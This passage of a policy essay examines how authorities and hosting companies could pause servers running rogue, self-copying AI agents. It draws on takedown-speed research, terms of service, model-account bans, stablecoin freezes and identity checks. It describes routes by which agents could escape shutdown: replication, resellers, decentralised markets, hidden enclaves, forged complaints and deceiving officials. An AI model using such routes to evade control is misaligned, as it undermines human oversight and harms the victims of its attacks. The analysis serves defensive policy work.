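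Automatic expiry protects the customer when nobody gets round to a review. If a judge hasn't confirmed the pause after 72 hours, the host resumes the server. Under the American bill, by contrast, an order stands if the Secretary fails to answer the company's petition. But with automatic expiry, a dangerous agent could restart because the court was too busy to review the pause in time. The requesting state would therefore need to book the hearing when it requests the pause, and the judge could extend the pause for a few days if evidence was still arriving.

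### Practising the shutdown

No court or government has tried these powers or protocols on a rogue agent. Officials might discover during an attack that a phone number is out of date, that a host can't pause a server without deleting its memory, or that nobody on duty is authorised to sign the request. Colgan and colleagues note that the sites able to run a frontier system are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those able to train one. A drill at three well-known data centres would therefore miss most of the sites where such a system could run.

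In a more useful exercise, the organisers would put a harmless program on an ordinary rented server abroad and ask the other country to pause it late on a Saturday. They should time every step and include a few false requests to see whether anyone refuses them. They should then restore the server and check that a customer's data would have survived. Publishing the times would let others see whether the one-hour deadline was realistic, though the organisers would have to withhold details that could help someone delay a shutdown.

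Faster reporting can help shorten the search for a server nobody has noticed, which drills don't do. Under the British cyber bill, data centre operators would have to send the national cyber security centre an initial notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. The duty also covers incidents that have not yet interrupted a service, but it begins only when the operator knows something is wrong.

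### Would the order come too late?

Slashdot quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that a British kill switch for emergencies "will do little to protect you" from superintelligent systems built in the United States. He may well be right about such systems, which could perhaps deceive the officials in charge of the switch or prepare for its use. But the agents Palisade tested were much weaker, and pausing a server would have stopped any one of them.

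The Cabinet Office's objection is also weaker against a local shutdown than against a national block on a model. Ordering a British host to pause a server stops the instance there, even if the model is still available elsewhere. A copy abroad could still keep running, which is a reason to have partners who can also act.

Timing is the harder problem because, on the July figures, investigators might need nine days to find the first server, and an agent could make several copies in that time. A protocol would help more with later servers. If officials found each one in a day and had it paused two hours later, the line of an agent that copied itself every two days would be certain to die out, as long as every copy stayed on servers covered by the agreement. If the agent copied itself daily, the line of each remaining instance would have about a 92% chance of dying out. With ten such instances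 still running, the chance of all ten lines dying out would be only about 45%, so the effect of even a one-hour order depends heavily on how early officials can start using it.

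## Relying on providers' terms of service

A hosting company can pause a server without an emergency power or an agreement between governments, because the customer accepted that possibility in the terms of service when renting the machine. In the hospital case, the hospital could send its attack logs to the second host, and an employee of the host could suspend the account the same afternoon without any action by the prosecutor.

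The host, unlike a court, already controls the server, and usually only has to decide that the customer has broken its rules before shutting it down. A company with data centres in ten countries can apply the same contract in all of them. Local law may limit what the company can do, and the customer may sue, but the server is off in the meantime.

### What the customer has already agreed to

The large providers' terms give them broad discretion to suspend customers. In 2025, Amazon's cloud agreement let it suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it determined that the customer's use posed a security risk to Amazon's services or anyone else. Google's cloud terms normally gave a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of the acceptable-use rules, but Google could suspend the service at once if it suspected an outsider had gained access to the account.

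Neither company would have to work out whether a person or a program had carried out the activity. Amazon's agreement made customers responsible for what happened under their accounts "regardless of whether the activities are authorized by you", which would cover an account that an agent had taken over.

Model providers have similar rules. OpenAI's terms required anyone registering an account to give "accurate and complete information", and let it close accounts that could cause harm. In 2025 Anthropic added rules against using its models to break into computers and networks, partly because of the growth of agents. An agent that signs up under an invented name breaks terms like OpenAI's as soon as it registers, so a provider could act against it even if it had harmed nobody, which would be much harder for a court.

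When an agent has no owner, the lack of a legal person complicates a court order, but it also makes suspending the agent less risky for the host, because nobody could sue for breach of contract.

The terms, however, allow the host to act but don't require it to. The hospital isn't a party to the contract and can't enforce it, so how quickly the server goes offline depends on whether the host wants to help.

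### Four hours for a fake bank, a month for abuse images

*The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) compared how long different kinds of illegal website stayed online. Some of the sites used fast-flux hosting, in which a web address points to a constantly changing set of machines.

| Type of site | Sites | Average time online | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing on hijacked machines, known to the company impersonated | 105 | 3.5 hours | 0 hours |
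| Phishing on free web hosting, known to the company impersonated | 240 | 4.3 hours | 0 hours |
| Phishing on fast-flux networks | 314 | 96 hours | 25.5 hours |
| Fake escrow agents | 696 | 222 hours | 24.5 hours |
| Sites recruiting people to launder stolen money | 67 | 308 hours | 188 hours |
| Child sexual abuse images | 2,585 | 719 hours | 288 hours |
| Pharmacies on fast-flux networks | 82 | 1,371 hours | 1,405 hours |

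A median of zero means that most of the sites had gone before the researchers first checked them.

Ordinary phishing sites disappeared more than 150 times faster than child sexual abuse images, even though such images are illegal almost everywhere and no law prescribed what a phishing notice had to contain or how a host had to respond. Moore and Clayton attribute the difference to who requested the removals. Companies that lose money to phishing send requests directly to hosts anywhere in the world, usually without involving police or courts.

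The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), Britain's hotline for abuse images, directly contacted only British hosts, which it expected to remove the material within two days. If a site was hosted abroad, the IWF told that country's police, and perhaps a partner hotline, and took no further action. It said that writing to foreign hosts would be "treading on other people's toes". The foreign police had to pass the report to a local force, and they often cared more about catching the offenders than about removing the site quickly.

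The four-hour average covers only sites that the impersonated company knew about. Sites it had missed lasted more than 100 hours on average. Moore and Clayton didn't know how the abuse sites were hosted, so technical differences may explain part of the gap. The fast-flux sites are better evidence for their explanation. Pharmacies and phishing sites used the same technique, but the pharmacies lasted 14 times longer, apparently because nobody was trying to remove them.

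Banks also ignored the sites that recruited money launderers, although those sites helped the phishing gangs. A bank that paid to remove one might only have helped its competitors. An agent that did a little harm to each of several hundred organisations could benefit in the same way, because any organisation that got it removed would mostly be helping the others. A hospital under attack has a strong reason to complain, but it may not know whom to write to or what evidence a hosting provider needs.

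More recent British figures fit the explanation. According to the IWF's *UK hosted child sexual abuse imagery*, 87% of the notices it sent to British hosts in 2024 led to removal within 24 hours, and the fastest removal took four minutes. Takedown speeds elsewhere are still inconsistent. Digital Watch's *IWF data shows 63% of global child abuse content* gives this as one reason why hosts in the European Union accounted for 63% of the 310,437 addresses the IWF acted on in 2025.

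### How quickly providers respond now

Axur, a company that sells takedown services, reported removing about 44,000 phishing sites in 2025, with a median time online of 9.76 hours. It has a commercial reason to publish favorable figures, and its experienced staff may get faster answers than a hospital would.

Ordinary hosts have been much slower with malware. The volunteer project abuse.ch (2018) notified more than 600 hosting companies over two months. Only 16% reacted within six hours on average, and 2% within one hour. By January 2019, sites distributing malware stayed online for an average of eight days and ten hours, according to abuse.ch (2019).

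Much of the newer research measures how quickly domain registrars act. Registrars can disable a site's domain name but can't switch off its server. The measured times depend heavily on which event the researchers use as the endpoint. *INFERMAL* (2025) notes that defenders typically deal with phishing within a day after it appears on a blocklist, while *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found an average of 11.5 days between detecting a phishing domain and cancelling its registration. Both can be right, because a host may remove the page long before anyone cancels the domain. One registrar, NiceNIC (2026), reported an average response time of 2.0 days in April 2026 and suspended 79% of the domains it received complaints about.

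Botnet control servers, which direct hacked computers, are a closer match for a rogue agent's server. Spamhaus (2026), an organisation that tracks them, found 14,952 new ones in the first half of 2026. The network with the most had 1,017 new servers but only 77 active ones. If about 77 were running at any moment and new ones appeared at a steady rate, each lasted about two weeks on average after Spamhaus first saw it. This is a rough estimate, and servers on other networks may last much longer or less long.

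The table applies the birth–death model to an agent whose instances each make one copy a day. To each of several response times, it adds the one day that investigators might need to find a later server.

| Average time for the host to act | Total takedown time | Chance that the line dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 25 hours | 96% |
| 4.3 hours, as for known phishing sites | 28.3 hours | 85% |
| 2 days | 3 days | 33% |
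| 2 weeks | 15 days | 7% |

The model uses average times, so a few very slow hosts strongly affect its results. Among all the phishing sites on free web hosting in Moore and Clayton's study, including those the company missed, the median lifetime was still zero, but the average was 47.6 hours. Axur's average could likewise be much higher than its median.

### What a reluctant host responds to

A small host makes little money from each customer. If it rents out a server for $5 a month and pays an employee $30 an hour, ten minutes spent on a complaint costs a month's revenue from that customer. *Behind the Curtain*, a study of how shared hosting companies respond to warnings, includes a category for the attitude "Our infrastructure does not care about phishing" in its 2025 coding scheme.

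In 2020, Dutch investigators raided a host with a bad reputation and copied its records, which gave a rare view of such decisions. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) analysed 1.3 million abuse reports from nine years. The company notified its customers of only about 2.6% of them, after a median of 48 hours. Most of the ignored reports concerned copyright, and without those the share passed on to customers was 9.7%.

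A notice to a customer also does not shut down the customer's service. Bijmans and colleagues found only four customers whose contracts the company had ended over abuse. All four cases involved attacks that flooded other computers with traffic and could also slow the company's own network.

The identity of the reporter made a large difference.

| Reporter or channel | Subject | Share of reports that led to a customer notice |
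|---|---|---|
| The host's own takedown website | Child sexual abuse images | 94% |
| Spamhaus | Botnet control servers | 84% |
| Netcraft, a takedown company | Phishing | 72% |
| Spamhaus | Spam | 60% |
| IWF | Child sexual abuse images | 16% |

Spamhaus had influence because many email systems refuse messages from addresses on its blocklist. If a host ignores a listing, Spamhaus can extend it to neighbouring addresses and eventually to the whole network. In 2011 the hosting company told one customer that it hadn't cared about the first listings, but now thousands of people couldn't send email. Customers with a botnet server on Spamhaus's list had six hours to fix the problem before an automatic suspension.

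The company also acted on reports from Level 3, a carrier that connected it to the rest of the internet, possibly because it feared losing the connection. In November 2008, two carriers disconnected McColo, a Californian host that served several spam networks, and the world's volume of spam fell by more than half almost immediately. It recovered over the following months as the spammers found other hosts. Disconnecting a host also cuts off its innocent customers, so it makes more sense as a last resort against a host that repeatedly ignores good evidence of abuse.

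The threat of liability can also lead providers to act. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers posted 50 artificial nude images of invented people on X. They reported half as copyright violations and half under X's own rules against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others within three weeks. American copyright law protects a platform from liability for its users' material if it removes the material promptly after a valid notice, while enforcing its own rules brought X no comparable protection.

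A legislature could offer hosts a similar bargain for rogue agents, protecting those that pause a server in good faith on credible evidence and holding those that ignore such evidence liable for later damage. The protection might persuade a cautious host, but the threat of liability would have little effect on a host outside the country's jurisdiction. The Dutch company replied "DMCA is USA law. We are not in the USA" when a customer asked about American copyright law.

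Trusted reporters seem more promising across borders. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to prioritise reports of illegal content from approved organisations, but this duty doesn't extend to companies that only rent out servers. Bijmans and colleagues question why each member state should appoint its own reporters for malware, when one European or worldwide organisation could do the work. An organisation that could check a rogue agent's files and answer a host's questions at any hour would be useful for the same reason.

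### Resellers and hosts that won't help

A reseller rents servers from a host and rents them out again, so a complaint has to pass through another company before it reaches the person using the machine. Resellers were among the Dutch company's most abusive customers. One drew more than 18,000 reports over malware, phishing and password-guessing attacks, but the company never ended its contract. Another lost all its servers after thousands of reports, argued with the company, and then continued doing business with it.

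The host at the top of the chain can still pause the machine. But it may not know which of the reseller's customers is responsible, and suspending the reseller's whole account could cut off hundreds of customers. It could instead require resellers to act within a few hours and pause the individual server if they don't. Spamhaus also wants networks to make sure all their resellers check new customers.

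A fairly small number of networks carry most known malware. In April 2026, 50 networks accounted for 95% of the malicious web addresses in the *topDNS Report* (2026) by eco, a German internet industry association. Their share of malicious servers may be different, because one server can have thousands of addresses. Even so, better cooperation from a few dozen companies could make a large difference.

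Many of those companies are well known. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) suggests that attackers prefer reputable infrastructure because other networks are reluctant to block it. It recommends that security researchers and the large providers share automated takedown systems. Some attackers put their sites behind a proxy, a service that relays traffic and hides the server's real address, so a victim may have to ask the proxy company who hosts the site.

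Large providers can improve quickly. *Botnet Spotlight* (Arnold, 2026) reports that the number of live botnet control servers at five large networks fell by 41% to 76% in the second half of 2025. Arnold expected the criminals to move to less responsive hosts. Spamhaus's count of new control servers fell by 30% overall in the next six months, so some criminals may have given up or escaped detection instead. A rogue agent that needed only one server would be harder to discourage.

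Decentralised computing markets, where many separate owners rent out their machines through shared software, could be another refuge because there may be no central company with an abuse desk. Allen and colleagues warn that combining AI agents with decentralisation could create "unstoppable autonomous agents", but find that mainstream AI has hardly adopted decentralised infrastructure.

Each machine in such a market still has an owner who can switch it off, but it is difficult to persuade the owner that there is a reason to. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that hides its contents from the machine's owner, who would then have to rely on outside evidence. Switching the machine off would also achieve very little if the market's software automatically moved the job to another machine.

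### Closing the model account

An API-dependent agent sends its instructions to the model provider with every request, so the provider can see much more of what the agent is doing than a host can, unless a privacy agreement limits what the provider may read or keep. The provider could also search its other accounts for the same instructions and find instances that nobody had reported. That search would miss copies with different instructions.

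A provider can take days to decide which accounts to close, even though closing one takes moments. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic spent ten days investigating the extent of the operation, and banned accounts as it identified them. Closing the first account immediately would have stopped some attacks sooner, but might have warned the group before Anthropic found the others.

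The Russian-speaking criminal's botnet shows two other limits of this approach. His instruction file told Gemini that he was an authorised security tester, and Trend Micro warns that users could deceive any capable model in similar ways. If he had lost his Google account, he might simply have switched to another company's model. His control server would also have kept running without any model.

Some companies sell access to many providers' models through one account, and Qu and colleagues note that some of these companies accept cryptocurrency. When a customer uses such an intermediary, the model provider may see only the intermediary's account, and would have to ask the intermediary to cut off the right customer. The intermediary has good reason to respond quickly if the provider could otherwise close its whole account.

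### Freezing a stablecoin wallet

The companies behind the largest stablecoins can freeze their own tokens, so Marino and Juels's claim that nobody can ever freeze an account on a blockchain is right for bitcoin but not for these stablecoins. The owner of a frozen wallet still has the private key, but the token's software blocks transfers. The freeze applies in every country at once. The GENIUS Act, a US law of July 2025, requires licensed issuers to be able to freeze tokens so that they can obey lawful orders.

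But a freeze can take longer than a payment. Tether, the largest issuer, requires several people to approve each freeze, so that a single stolen key can't freeze customers' money. The analysis company AMLBot reported in May 2025 that one freeze took effect 44 minutes after the first step. It estimated that wallet owners had moved about $78 million during such gaps since 2017. Tether had frozen more than $2 billion by then, so the amount moved was less than 4% of the amount frozen. The gaps would matter more with a rogue agent, which could check its wallet continuously and needs very little money to rent a server.

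Issuers could shorten the gap by collecting all the approvals before starting the freeze. They would still need time to decide whether they had the right wallet, and that time is harder to measure because the decision happens inside the company.

Like INTERPOL's payment stops, a freeze comes too late for rent that the agent has already paid. It also doesn't affect money the agent holds in bitcoin.

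### Checking who the customer is

Identity checks can stop an agent from renting a server. They can also give investigators a name to follow up, which may help if a person launched the agent. Spamhaus recommends that networks verify customers before providing a service, and treats a high number of new botnet servers as a sign that a network or its resellers are not doing this properly.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers verify their foreign customers. Providers would have to collect details such as names, addresses and means of payment, and make sure foreign resellers did the same. A provider could get an exemption by running an approved programme to prevent abuse. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule by mid-2025.

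Even a final rule would leave large gaps. It would apply to American providers and their resellers, but an agent could rent from a foreign company. Under the proposal, a customer who appeared to be American would avoid the full foreign-customer check. As the Modal case showed, an agent may also use an account belonging to a real customer who has passed every check.

Stricter checks also burden honest customers. Some people lack the right documents, and a journalist or dissident may have good reasons not to give a hosting company a passport. A host could reduce this burden by asking for stronger proof only from customers who rent machines able to run a large model. That would mainly affect self-hosted agents, so model providers would need to check the customers behind API-dependent ones.

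### Forged complaints and innocent customers

Hosts that act quickly on complaints can also be easy to fool. Moore and Clayton describe an experiment in which researchers posted an extract from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, published in the nineteenth century, with a British host and an American one, then complained anonymously that it was still in copyright. The British host removed it, but the American host kept it online because the researchers wouldn't declare under penalty of perjury that the complaint was true. In a similar Dutch test, seven of ten providers removed an out-of-copyright text, taking between three hours and three days.

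A rogue agent that forged complaints could also hide a genuine report among thousands of useless ones. The Dutch host received the same automated complaint from one system every 15 seconds, or 5,760 times a day. Hosts could review reports from registered accounts first, because they would already have checked the account holders' identities.

Customers often can't appeal effectively. American copyright law lets a customer contest a removal, but the host then waits 10 to 14 days before restoring the material, which is too long for a clinic whose booking system is offline. EU law requires hosts to give most customers reasons for a restriction, but its requirement to run an internal complaints system applies to online platforms and not to companies that only rent out servers. Suing the host would usually cost far more than the server.

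A host that paused a server after an urgent report could ask the customer to prove their identity in a live call. A real customer could explain what the server was for and get it back within an hour or two. Today's agents would probably fail such a check, although better fake video could change that. If an agent had taken over the account, the real customer could help the host remove the agent before the server restarted.

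Some innocent customers would be asleep when the call came, or unwilling to identify themselves. A human reviewer should look at those cases within a day and restore the server if the evidence is weak, even if the customer hasn't answered.
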